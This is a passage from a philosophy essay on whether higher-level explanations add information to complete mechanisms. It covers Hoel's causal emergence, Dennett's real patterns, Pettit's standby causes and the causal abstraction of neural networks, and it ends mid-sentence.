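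### Where the extra half-bit comes from

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, attribute Hoel's results to his use of averages and to the equal chance he gives each state, which comes from outside the system. In the eight-state example, these equal chances mean that grouping the states also changes the experiment. The experimenter picks one of the first seven states 7/8 of the time in the detailed description, but picks A, the group of those seven, only half the time in the grouped description.

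If A and B keep their original weights of 7/8 and 1/8, then H(E) = −(7/8) log₂ (7/8) − (1/8) log₂ (1/8) ≈ 0.54 bits. No uncertainty remains once we know what the experimenter picked, so the effective information is again 0.54 bits. Conversely, if an experimenter with the detailed description picks the eighth state half the time and each of the others 1/14 of the time, the effective information, if we still call it that, rises to 1 bit.

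| How often she picks one of the first seven states | Detailed description | Grouped description |
|---|---|---|
| 7/8 of the time | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table. Within each row, grouping makes no difference. More generally, the data-processing inequality implies that merging states can never increase this kind of information if the experimenter's choices stay the same.

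Hoel accepts that changing the description changes the mix of interventions, and he thinks this is how a coarser model makes better use of a system. He also has a reasonable defence of equal weights. Someone testing a light switch tries it on and off about equally often, without counting how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position. But this is only a reason for choosing certain experiments, and someone who knew about all the atoms could choose the same ones and learn at least as much.

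Eberhardt and Lee also object that Hoel's method can merge states with quite different effects, which makes an intervention on the merged state ambiguous. For example, two people can have the same total cholesterol but different amounts of each type, and so different risks of heart disease. Hoel gets a definite answer by averaging over the merged states with equal weights, but the average may not match any actual case. Woodward's requirement of conditional irrelevance would rule out such a merger.

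The other objection is that Hoel's method can give different results depending on whether we group the states before or after working out what happens over two time steps, though one would expect the order not to matter. So the level at which causes seem to emerge may depend on how often someone happens to measure the system.

### Hoel's revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of equal weights and says that the new theory, unlike the old one, doesn't depend on them, although he still recommends them. He also keeps only the grouped descriptions that correctly predict the system's behaviour over the next five steps from every possible starting state. This largely deals with the ambiguity problem. It also means that these groupings should stay accurate over several steps, though the method might choose a different grouping if someone measured the system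 less often.

One of the theory's two scores for a description equals the old effective information divided by log₂ *n*, its largest possible value with *n* states. In the eight-state example, the detailed description scores 0.54/3 ≈ 0.18. The grouped description scores 1 with equal weights and 0.54/1 = 0.54 with the original weights. So there is still a gain when the weights stay the same, as Hoel claims. The grouped description is then closer to its maximum, but the amount of information is 0.54 bits in both cases, and the score rises only because the maximum falls from 3 bits to 1.

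The other score is harder to dismiss. Hoel calculates it by adding the average *sufficiency* of causes (how likely the effect is given the cause) to their average *necessity* (how unlikely the effect would be if another possible cause had occurred instead) and subtracting 1. The detailed description has a sufficiency of 0.25 and a necessity of about 0.89, so it scores about 0.14. In the grouped description, A is sufficient and necessary for A, and B for B, so the score is 1 whatever the weights are.

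Part of this gain comes from changing the effect, since it is harder to ensure that the system will be in state 3 than that it will be somewhere in A. For a fair comparison, we can ask in both cases only whether the next state is in A or B. State 2 is then sufficient for A, and so is each of the other six states in A. But each has a necessity of only 1/7. If the experimenter had picked one of the other seven states at random instead of state 2, for example, the next state would still have been in A with probability 6/7. The average score is 0.25 for the detailed causes and 1 for the grouped ones, and this difference doesn't depend on changing the weights or the effect.

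The surviving part of causal emergence is therefore close to Yablo's point about the pigeon. State 2 is enough for A but not required for it, just as scarlet was enough for the pecking but not required. Hoel's revised theory quantifies this and drops the claim that the coarser description overrides the finer one, holding instead that each level makes its own contribution. But the number still depends on which alternatives we count. If the only alternative to state 2 is state 8, as cyan was the only alternative to scarlet, then state 2 is fully necessary for A, and grouping the states gains nothing.

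## Whether the higher-level account adds anything to a complete mechanism

A complete mechanistic account seems to already contain whatever a higher-level account could add. Anyone who has the full table for Hoel's eight-state system can work out from the table alone that the first seven states lead only to one another. The same may be true of the flask, peg and pigeon examples. If this objection is right, Jackson and Pettit found two kinds of information only because they compared coarse explanations with incomplete fine-grained ones.

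### What a complete mechanism would include

"The mechanism" can mean very different amounts of information. A *partial story*, such as the one about molecule 417, describes some of what happened. A *full state* gives the position and velocity of every molecule in the water and the glass at one moment. A *full list* adds the laws by which molecules move and bonds break, along with every other arrangement of molecules in the range of circumstances.

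A toy machine with three switches and a bell makes it easier to see what follows from each of these. Switches 1 and 2 are up, switch 3 is down, and the bell rings. We can write this position as 110. Someone explains that the bell rang because at least two switches were up, and that it rings whenever at least two are up.

The partial story that switch 2 was up entails neither half of this explanation. The full state, 110, entails that at least two switches were up, because the switches' positions determine how many are up. But it doesn't entail the general claim. Another machine might ring only when switches 1 and 2 are both up, so it would also ring at 110 but not at 011. To check the general claim, we need to know the rule that connects the switches to the bell and apply it to positions the switches were never in. Four positions have at least two switches up (110, 101, 011 and 111), and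 the claim is true if the bell rings in all four.

| What we know | Were at least two switches up? | Does the bell ring whenever at least two are up? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial story: switch 2 was up | Not settled | Not settled |
| Full state: 110 | Settled | Not settled |
| Full list: 110, the rule and all eight positions | Settled | Settled |

Likewise, the flask's full state settles that the water was boiling, but not what boiling water would have done to the glass if the molecules had been arranged differently, while the full list settles both.

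How much a state leaves open also depends on how much of the world it covers. Lewis thought the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever summary of the universe's whole history best balances simplicity and strength. If so, a complete description of that history would settle the laws too, but a complete description of one flask would not.

The claim that neither kind of information contains the other therefore holds only for partial stories, not for full lists. Jackson, at least, would have found this conclusion hard to reject. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he argued that if physicalism is true, a rich enough physical description of the world entails every other truth about it, which would include the fact that boiling water cracks thin flasks. He also argued that someone who understood the words could in principle work those truths out from the description.

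This does not justify Elster and Taylor's preference for fine-grained explanations, which Jackson and Pettit criticized. Nobody has a full list of the details, and adding a few more to a partial explanation doesn't make it complete.

### Limited minds or the world

A defender of higher-level explanation can reply that having a list is different from understanding what follows from it. The number 8,051 determines its factors, 83 and 97, but most people could know the number for years without knowing them. Likewise, someone could spend her life reading the full list for the flask and never notice that boiling cracks it.

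This is true, but it is a large concession. If information rules out possibilities, then the factors of 8,051 add no information to the number, since it has the same factors in every possible world. On this reply, the sentence about boiling helps people who can't do the calculation, but a being who saw all the consequences of the list at once would have no use for the sentence.

How much this matters depends on whether explaining something requires that somebody understand it. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues describe a current dispute that depends partly on this question. Some artificial neural networks are good at predicting the activity of neurons in the ventral visual system, the part of the brain that recognises objects. One predicted how neurons would respond to new images much better than traditional models did. Researchers can look up every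 number in such a network, yet they disagree about whether it explains how the visual system works. Some think that a simplified model, even an inaccurate one, explains a system if it gives insight into how the system is organised. Others think that a model can explain a system even if people barely understand the model.

If explanation requires understanding, the full list for the flask explains nothing to anybody, and people need a higher-level account. But this defense makes the value of higher-level accounts depend on the audience. As Colaço and colleagues point out, what counts as intelligible varies between groups of scientists and changes as they get used to new ideas. People who build neural networks probably find them less mysterious than outsiders do. If the sentence about boiling is valuable only because it is easy to grasp, it is less valuable to a chemist than to a child, and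 might have no value to future people who are cleverer than we are.

They also distinguish between understanding a model and understanding how it maps onto the thing it represents. In the flask example, someone might understand every line of the list and still not know which arrangements of molecules count as boiling. She needs this mapping as well as the list to derive the claim about boiling, and she could not get it from a list that doesn't contain the word "boiling".

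That suggests another reply, which is that the list contains all the positions but doesn't identify which grouping of them matters, in this case grouping by the number of raised switches. The toy machine's eight positions form 2⁸ = 256 different sets, each corresponding to a condition such as "switch 1 is up" or "an odd number of switches are up". With thirty switches there are about a billion positions, and the number of sets has more than 300 million digits.

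However, a being that was patient enough could find this out by searching. Of the 256 sets, only eight both contain the actual position and guarantee that the bell rings. The largest of them contains exactly the positions with at least two switches up. Once at least two are up, which ones they are makes no difference to whether the bell rings. Woodward called this kind of fact conditional irrelevance, and it depends on how the machine works, not on who is looking at it.

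The comparative claim therefore describes a fact about the world. We need to state it separately only because of our limitations, since we can't read it off a list that we could never write down. Jackson and Pettit were right that someone can know the process and not know the comparative claim, if "the process" means something that a person could actually know.

The largest set of switch positions that guarantees the ringing is the set of all positions in which the bell rings. If "at least two switches were up" were only a name for that set, the explanation would amount to saying that the bell rang because the switches were in a position in which it rings.

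### Sleeping powers and fragile glass

People have mocked explanations like this since at least 1673, when Molière wrote *The Imaginary Invalid*. In the play, examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they applaud him. Lewis found a little information in this answer, but it doesn't help someone who already knows that opium causes sleep and wants to know why.

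Jackson and Pettit made a similar concession about the fragility of a glass. Suppose a glass breaks when someone knocks it off a table. Its fragility programs for the breaking, since anything fragile has some structure that gives way when struck. But they accepted that once we understand the glass's molecular structure and how it led to the breaking, saying "it was fragile" adds nothing.

This concession is bigger than it may seem, because fragility meets most of the standards philosophers have proposed for higher-level properties. It is multiply realizable, since biscuits and icicles are fragile too. It ensures that the object has some property suited to producing the break. It is proportional to the effect, since any other fragile object would probably have broken and a tough one would not. So none of these standards distinguishes an informative higher-level property from an empty one.

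Fragility differs from boiling in two ways. We can use a thermometer to find out that water is boiling before anything has cracked. Once we know it is boiling, we can also predict that it will cook an egg and scald a hand. Fragility is just the tendency to break easily. If our only evidence that the glass was fragile is that it broke, we have learned nothing more about the glass than that it tended to break easily.

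This suggests a test for whether a higher-level property does more than rename the outcome:

1. We can find out whether the property is present without relying on the outcome that it is supposed to explain.
2. Knowing that the property is present allows us to predict something beyond that outcome.

Suppose a gambler says that he won because he was on a lucky streak. He may also predict that he will win the next hand, so his explanation meets the second condition. But the only evidence for the streak is that he has been winning, so the explanation doesn't meet the first.

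"At least two switches were up" passes the test because we can count the raised switches with the bell disconnected, and the count might also predict how much current the machine draws. "The switches were in a ringing position" describes the same four positions but fails unless we can recognise them without the bell. So the test applies to descriptions and what we know about them, not just to sets of states.

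A word like "fragile" can explain something on one occasion and nothing on another. If a shopkeeper drops one glass from a crate and it shatters, she has evidence that the others are fragile too. When a second glass breaks in the post, its fragility gives her some explanation of why it broke when the steel cup in the same parcel did not, and a reason to wrap the next one better. Calling the glass fragile would still add nothing for someone who knew its molecular structure and what follows from it.

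A property can pass the test without explaining anything. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, recall the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a falling barometer, which regularly comes before a storm. The barometer helps us predict rain and wind, but the storm would still have come if someone had smashed it. The test therefore rules out empty explanations, while ruling out false ones requires asking what would happen if someone intervened.

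### Why the balloon popped and why gases expand

Philosophers who think that explanations in biology and neuroscience describe mechanisms have their own version of Molière's joke. They complain about *phenomenal models*, which describe what goes into a mechanism and what comes out but nothing about the causal structure inside it. "The hippocampus stores memories because it has the function of storing memories" is as empty as the dormitive virtue. Woodward and another philosopher, Michael Rescorla, replied that this complaint would also condemn good explanations, such as those that use the ideal gas law,

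*pV* = *nRT*,

where *p* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of it, *T* its temperature above absolute zero and *R* a constant. The law doesn't mention molecules, yet it seems to explain things.

Siegel and Craver argue that the answer depends on what the higher-level account is supposed to explain. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law helps to explain the popping because it shows how the volume depends on the temperature. Suppose the balloon started at 20 °C (293 K), would burst if it grew by 15%, and stayed at about the same pressure. The law implies that it would pop at about 337 K, or 64 °C, so Anna could have saved it by using a cooler setting. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact more precisely. To explain it, we have to describe the molecules and how hard they strike the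 walls.

Siegel and Craver call an explanation *etiological* if it cites earlier causes of an event, and *constitutive* if it describes how the parts of a system work together to produce its behaviour. For example, the kidney regulates how concentrated the blood is. One could explain this etiologically, by how the kidney evolved, or constitutively, by what its parts are doing now. Only constitutive explanations have to include some information about the underlying mechanism, but they need not include every detail, and on this view adding details doesn't necessarily improve them.

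The gas law therefore passes the test when the question is about a particular balloon, because Anna can read the temperature without waiting for the balloon to pop. It fails when the question is about gases in general, because their expansion is what the law describes. Whether a description is empty depends on the question, just as the best explanation of the rabbit's death depended on the foil.

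Rescorla's main example comes from psychology. According to Bayesian models of perception, the visual system estimates what is in front of us by combining the light reaching the eye with prior expectations about what is there. Siegel and Craver accept that such a model can explain why John sees a green circle, since it shows what he would have seen if the light or his past experience had been different. They deny that it explains why his visual system approximately follows Bayes' rule, for which we would need to know about development, evolution or the brain.

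This seems right, but even the explanation of what John sees needs some independent evidence about his expectations. If researchers choose the expectations that make the model fit his answer about the green circle, and have no other reason to attribute them to him, the model explains very little about that answer. If they estimate his expectations from his other judgments, or from what is common in his surroundings, the model could be wrong about his answer, so we learn something if it is right.

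A lower-level explanation can still have this fault. Neuroscientists have suggested that the brain stores expectations in the "tuning" of its sensory neurons, meaning roughly that they respond most readily to features that are common in the environment. Siegel and Craver think this may be a step towards a constitutive explanation, but they leave open whether "tuning" is only "a neural dormitive virtue". If all we know about the tuning is that it makes people perceive as if they had certain expectations, we have only applied the same description to neurons instead of to the person.

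### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

Many functional explanations are informative, though some are empty, such as "It stores memories because that is its function". In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that an informative one explains a complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing how they combine. On his account, a part gets its function from the role it plays in this analysis. The heart pumps and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain how blood carries food and oxygen around the body, so pumping is its function in an analysis of circulation.

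One of his illustrations is an assembly line. We can explain how a factory builds cars by describing a sequence of stations, where each worker does a task that needs little skill, such as tightening four bolts, and nobody has to know how to build a car. It would be useless to answer instead that the factory has a car-building capacity.

Cummins thought that such an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one, differ from it in kind, and are organised in a complicated way. The dormitive virtue does as badly as possible on all three counts, because it "analyses" the power to cause sleep into the power to cause sleep. The colleague's explanation of the network does somewhat better. On its functional reading, the network estimates each answer's length and counts that length in the answer's favour. Estimating length is much simpler than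 judging answers, and different in kind. But the account describes little organisation, so it doesn't explain much about how the network works.

A good analysis can still be wrong, because different sets of simple capacities can produce the same complex one. Two children may both answer 56 when asked to multiply 7 by 8, one by adding 8 seven times and the other by remembering a table. To decide which analysis is true of which child, we need to test what each predicts besides the answer. The child who adds should take longer over 9 × 8 than over 3 × 8, and if she miscounts the eights, her answer will tend to be off by 8. The child who remembers may answer both equally fast, and her mistakes may be numbers from the wrong row of the table.

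Woodward mentions models that explain how people recover a whole memory from part of it, using networks in which each stored pattern can fill in its own missing pieces. These models leave out most of the facts about real neurons. Siegel and Craver say that such a model is merely phenomenal if it only matches the inputs and outputs of remembering. But if it correctly represents how the real process is organised, they accept it as a constitutive explanation, though an incomplete one, even if it doesn't identify specific neurons. To escape the charge of renaming, a functional analysis therefore has to make a true claim about what happens between input and output, but it doesn't have to name the parts.

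### Goals and real patterns

We often explain what people do by what they want and believe. We do the same for animals, companies and, more recently, the personas that chatbots acquire in training. "She went to the kitchen because she wanted tea" can seem as empty as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" (a power to cause sleep), particularly if her going to the kitchen is our only evidence that she wanted tea.

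Saying that a woman walked to the kitchen because she wanted tea usually does more than redescribe her walk. She may have said ten minutes earlier that she wanted tea, and if the tin in the kitchen turns out to be empty, we can predict that she will try the cupboard, the neighbours or the shop. These movements are quite different, but each is a way to get tea. An explanation that cites a goal is most informative when behaviour changes with circumstances. If she had walked to the kitchen at four o'clock every day for years whether or not there was tea, "she wanted tea" would be a worse explanation than "she always does".

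Daniel Dennett thought that such patterns are really there. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined Martians who can predict everything we do by calculating the movements of our particles. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that he could have placed the same order with many other movements, with the same effect on the market.

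The Martians miss a comparative claim, so the same objection applies. If they have the full list, they can also calculate what would have happened had the broker used a different phone or placed the order in any other way. They can predict every case and have failed only to group the cases together, which a patient enough Martian could also do.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett gave a more exact account of when a pattern is real. Data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them bit by bit, whether or not anyone has thought of the shorter description. The description may contain some errors, since a slightly inaccurate summary can be worth having if it is much shorter.

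His main example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is either on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays the same at the next step, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. These rules determine everything that happens, yet some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal.

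Suppose a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells is empty except for one glider. Listing the state of every cell takes a million bits. Listing the locations of the glider's five cells takes about 100, and giving the glider's position, its direction and which of its four shapes it has takes about 24. The saving is greater when we predict where the glider will be after 400 steps. Applying the rules to every cell would take 400 million small calculations, while someone who knows how gliders move only has to shift it 100 cells along the diagonal, as long as it doesn't run into anything.

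"It's a glider" passes the test because we can recognise a glider from its shape before it moves, then predict its path and what it will do to the things it hits. This requires no new force in the rules. A being with enough time could make the same predictions without referring to gliders, but the shorter description would still exist.

But a brief description may summarise behaviour without explaining it. The network in the first example picked the longer answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs. Listing its choices one at a time takes 1,000 bits. Someone who can see how long the answers are, and knows that the network picks the longer one 90% of the time, needs only about 469 bits. So the choices contain a real pattern by Dennett's standard, whether the network responds to length or to the number of commas. Tide tables also compress many observations, but as Siegel and Craver point out, low tide does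 not cause high tide.

Dennett accepted that two observers could see different patterns in the same person's behaviour, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there might be no further fact about which observer had correctly described her beliefs. On his view, both patterns could be real. Anyone who hopes to find goals in a system's mechanism may find this harder to accept. To tell which pattern her actions depend on, we would need another kind of evidence, about what she does when the two descriptions conflict.

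### Causes that stand by

Some higher-level explanations cite things that had no effect on the event they explain. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, defends them with the example of a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing pushes the ball off course, so it never touches the posts. The posts don't explain why the ball started rolling straight or why it continued. But if a gust of wind had pushed the ball sideways, the posts would have sent it back, so they explain why its path was *resilient*, meaning that it would have stayed much the same under various disturbances. Pettit calls the posts standby causes.

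Pettit uses the idea to solve a problem about self-interest. Rational-choice theorists explain behaviour outside the market by assuming that people mostly want what is good for themselves. But when people help a friend, vote or return a phone call, they seem to think about friendship, duty and politeness. Pettit finds it implausible that they are all unconsciously calculating their own advantage. If they aren't, the theorists seem to be citing a process that isn't there. Pettit calls this the problem of the empty black box.

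Pettit's solution is that self-interest is on standby, like the posts. People act from habit and custom as long as this doesn't harm them too much. When it begins to, "alarm bells" ring, and they consider their own interests. An alarm might go off because the situation is unfamiliar, because a similar one turned out badly before, or because other people in the same position are doing better. Lewis had similarly written that conscious reasoning would override a habit as soon as the habit stopped serving a person's desires. On Pettit's reading, Lewis's theory of conventions, such as driving on the right, explains why conventions are resilient, not how they began or what keeps them going.

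Functional explanations in social science face the same problem. A sociologist might say that a society has religious rituals because they promote solidarity. In biology, natural selection can link a trait's effects to its presence, but in most societies there is no evidence that anything selected the rituals for this effect. Pettit thinks these explanations can also succeed if they are about resilience.

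A standby cause is a good example of what comparative information can add. The posts cause nothing, so someone who knew the complete causal history of the ball's path might not know that they existed, though a full state would include their position and a full list would entail what they would have done. Lewis could reply that he was talking about explaining events, and that resilience isn't an event. That seems fair, and Pettit agrees that resilience is a different thing to explain. But people want to know why a custom or an institution is hard to dislodge, and the full history of its causes may not tell them.

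Resilience is harder to separate from persistence with people than with balls. Suppose that 1,000 people follow a custom and that 5% of the remaining followers drift away each year. After twenty years, about 360 would be left. If self-interest brought back nine in ten of the drifters within the year, the custom would lose only 0.5% of its followers annually, and about 900 would be left. Self-interest would then act every year and be one of the actual causes of the custom's survival. It would be purely a standby cause only if nobody ever drifted, which is unlikely in any large group. In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) examines Pettit's view as a way to combine two theories of institutions, with rules explaining why regularities persist and self-interest explaining why they are resilient. Hindriks argues that the evidence doesn't support this division of labour.

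The greater danger is that a standby cause can explain anything. If people act selfishly, we can say self-interest is at work, and if they don't, we can say it is standing by. To avoid this, we need to specify beforehand what would make self-interest take over, and then see whether people behave differently when those conditions occur. Pettit says whether they do is an empirical question. His evidence is mostly the long tradition in political thought that few people resist temptation, including Plato's story of a ring that makes its wearer invisible and so free to do wrong without being caught. That tradition is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show when self-interest would take over in any particular case.

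One of Pettit's examples is slavery in the United States. Slaveholders often justified it in religious terms, but he suggests that their economic interests can still explain why it was so resilient up to the Civil War. Its survival can't be the evidence for this, since that is part of what the explanation is meant to explain. Better evidence would come from places or years in which owning slaves became unprofitable. If slaveholders there began to find religious reasons for giving up slavery, their economic interests were probably a standby cause of its resilience all along, whereas if they kept slaves at a loss, the standby cause was something else.

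## A formal test for higher-level accounts of a neural network

Researchers can check whether a higher-level account of a neural network stays true in circumstances that never arose by rerunning the network with some of its activations changed. Historians cannot do this for an account of slavery, because they cannot rerun history with different cotton prices. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out exactly what a higher-level account of a network has to get right. They use causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one.

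### Running a model and intervening on it

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. Geiger and colleagues' main example comes from a task for studying abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because the objects differ in both pairs. The answer is no for two diamonds and a smile with a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

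The model has seven variables. The inputs *A*₁ to *A*₄ describe the four objects, and each is 0 or 1. *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't. *B*₂ compares *A*₃ and *A*₄, and the output *C* compares *B*₁ and *B*₂, in the same way.

To run it, we set the inputs, compute *B*₁ and *B*₂, and then compute *C*. With inputs (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are unequal, so *B*₁ and *B*₂ are 0 and *C* is 1. With (1, 0, 0, 0), *B*₁ is 0, *B*₂ is 1 and *C* is 0.

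A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If we fix *B*₂ at 1, *A*₃ and *A*₄ no longer affect it, but *C* still depends on it. These are interventions in Woodward's sense, carried out on a model.

### What it takes for two models to match

Let *L* be the detailed (low-level) model and *H* the simple (high-level) one. They match if

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that we want the match to cover. In this equation:

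- *L*ᵢ is the detailed model after the intervention *i*.
- Run(*L*ᵢ) is the list of values that all its variables take when we run it.
- τ (tau) translates a list of values for the detailed model into a list of values for the simple one.
- ω (omega) translates interventions, so ω(*i*) is the intervention on the simple model that corresponds to *i*.
- Run(*H*_ω(i)) is the list of values that the simple model's variables take after that intervention.

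So we can intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the simple model. The condition requires both routes to give the same answer. If they always do, the simple model correctly describes what happens and what would happen under any of these interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the mathematics, gives the example of assembly code and the computer hardware that implements it by operating on bits of memory.

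The condition allows some very tangled translations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify where in the detailed model to find each high-level variable. *Constructive abstraction* is stricter. To show that *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L*, we sort the variables of *L* into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of *H*, and leave out any we don't need. Each group has its own map from the values of its variables to a value of the corresponding high-level variable. Only interventions on *L* that set whole groups count.

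### Three gates in thirteen units

Geiger and colleagues show how this works with a network of thirteen units, arranged as four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Every unit after the inputs applies the rule ReLU(*n*) = max(0, *n*), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁),
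*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If only *x*₁ is 1, *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0. If only *x*₂ is 1, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 1.

Let *a* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* = *h*₃ + *h*₄. The four units of the second hidden layer are then ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which comes to

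*y* = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)).

The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but the example works only if they are −0.99. With the printed sign, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98, which the mapping below would translate as "no" when the circuit's answer is "yes".

The mapping matches each input to itself. It matches *B*₁ to the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂) and *B*₂ to the pair (*h*₃, *h*₄), and gives each the value 1 if its two units are equal and 0 otherwise. *C* is 1 if *y* is 0 or less, and 0 otherwise. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the circuit.

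| Input | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Second hidden layer | *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 |

Both results match the circuit. If the weights were exactly −1, the second output would also be 0, and the network would classify every input as "yes".

Agreement on ordinary inputs only shows that the two models produce the same outputs. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, can test whether the hidden pairs play the role of *B*₁ and *B*₂. We run the network on one input and record the values of some units, then run it on another input, replacing those units' values with the recorded ones.

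For example, the input (0, 0, 1, 0) sets the hidden pairs to (0, 0) and (1, 0), so *y* is 0.01 and the answer is "no". We then rerun the network on the same input but set the first pair to (1, 0), its value when the input is (1, 0, 0, 0). Now *a* and *b* are both 1, so *y* is 0 and the answer is "yes". In the circuit, the corresponding intervention changes *B*₁ from 1 to 0. Since *B*₂ is already 0, *C* changes from 0 to 1. The two models again give the same answer, even though *x*₁ and *x*₂ were equal throughout.

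Each hidden pair has three possible values on these inputs, so there are nine combinations. But *y* depends only on *a* and *b*, each of which is 0 or 1, so we can check all nine with four sums. The circuit is right every time.

We could test the colleague's sentence about answer length in the same way. If some units carry the network's estimate of an answer's length, then copying their values from a run with a one-line answer should make the network treat the long paragraph as short. If the one-line answer also has many commas, the result will help show whether those units track length or commas.

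### Whichever unit fired

The values (1, 0) and (0, 1) are different states of the network, and an engineer's list would record which one occurred. The circuit doesn't distinguish them, since *B*₁ is 0 either way, but it adds that the answer would have been the same whichever of the two units had fired. This is comparative information in Jackson and Pettit's sense, with the interventions that ω covers as the range of circumstances. The example also satisfies Woodward's conditional irrelevance exactly, since it makes no difference which unit fired. Mäki's complaint still applies, though, because "exactly one of the first two hidden units is active" describes units and covers both states just as well as "*B*₁ = 0" does.

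The formalism makes a comparative claim precise enough to be proved wrong. Suppose we set both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 1. Because they are equal, the mapping gives *B*₁ the value 1. If the second pair is also equal, the circuit's answer is "yes". But in the network *a* is now 2 and *b* is 0, so *y* is 0.02 and the answer is "no". To keep the circuit and the network matched, we have to exclude (1, 1) from the mapping, which the definition permits because the maps don't have to cover every value.

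We have a sensible reason for excluding it. No input can produce it, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ can't both be positive. That reason is good enough for someone who only wants to know how the network behaves in ordinary use, but not for someone who plans to connect these units to another network that might set both to 1. We can use the equation to test whether the match holds across a given range of interventions, but not to explain why we should care about that range.

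The test also doesn't tell us which correct abstraction to use. A model with the four inputs, the output and one large rule connecting them passes, as does the whole network, taken as a summary of itself. We need the model with *B*₁ if we want to know what the network does with the first pair, but that reason for choosing it comes from our question rather than from the mathematics.

Geiger and colleagues raise a further difficulty about mistakes. A network might match the circuit except that it treats one pair of unequal objects as equal. A more complicated model that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, so strictly speaking the network would implement that model. But we may still prefer the original circuit, because it is simpler and because it lets us say that the network *misrepresented* that pair. Dennett described this choice between a simple pattern with some errors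 and a complicated one with none, and a test that requires an exact match will always select the complicated one.

### Redrawing the variables

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as this one. Training tends to spread information over many neurons, each of which helps carry several things at once. When Geiger and other colleagues examined a network that had learned the equality task, they couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the gates, but they did find a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations.

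For example, we can describe the state of two neurons with activations *p* and *q* by *p* + *q* and *p* − *q* instead, since we can recover *p* and *q* from these. Apart from a change of scale, this rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The sum *p* + *q* may track whether two objects are equal even if neither neuron does so alone. To change *p* + *q* without changing *p* − *q*, we change both neurons by the same amount.

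A *translation* is any such redescription that loses nothing. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of setting one digit of a number. A model whose variables are whole numbers has no variable for the hundreds digit, but we can still change that digit without changing the others. These operations behave like interventions on separate variables, because changes to two different digits can be made in either order and a second change to the same digit replaces the first.

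Geiger and colleagues then define a system as implementing a computation if, after some translation from a permitted class, the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system. The definition leaves the class open. It could be only rotations, all linear maps, or every possible translation.

A lot depends on the choice, as another of their examples shows. Suppose a system computes the final answer in a single step from all four inputs and stores it in *D*₂, which it copies to the output. A separate part, *D*₁, records whether the first two inputs are equal, but nothing uses this record. If we define a new variable that is 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal, it is 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal. So after this translation the system matches the three-gate circuit, even though it never compares the results of two equality checks.

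The oddity is in the interventions. To imitate fixing *B*₁ at 1, we have to fix *D*₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for *D*₂ with a new one that compares only the last two inputs. The system had no such rule before, so we have supplied part of the computation we were supposed to find.

### When everything implements everything

Philosophers met a cruder form of this problem long before anyone applied it to trained networks. If a system implements a program whenever its successive states can be paired with the program's, then a cooling stone implements any program, because we can label its first temperature "step one", its second "step two" and so on. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind against simple theories of implementation. David Chalmers replied with a requirement that most stones don't meet. He argued that a system must have separate parts whose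 causal relations mirror those of the program, including relations that hold in circumstances that didn't occur.

Causal abstraction has Chalmers's requirement built in, yet the problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every translation is allowed, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The match covers all interventions with values that inputs can produce. Their proof makes five assumptions:

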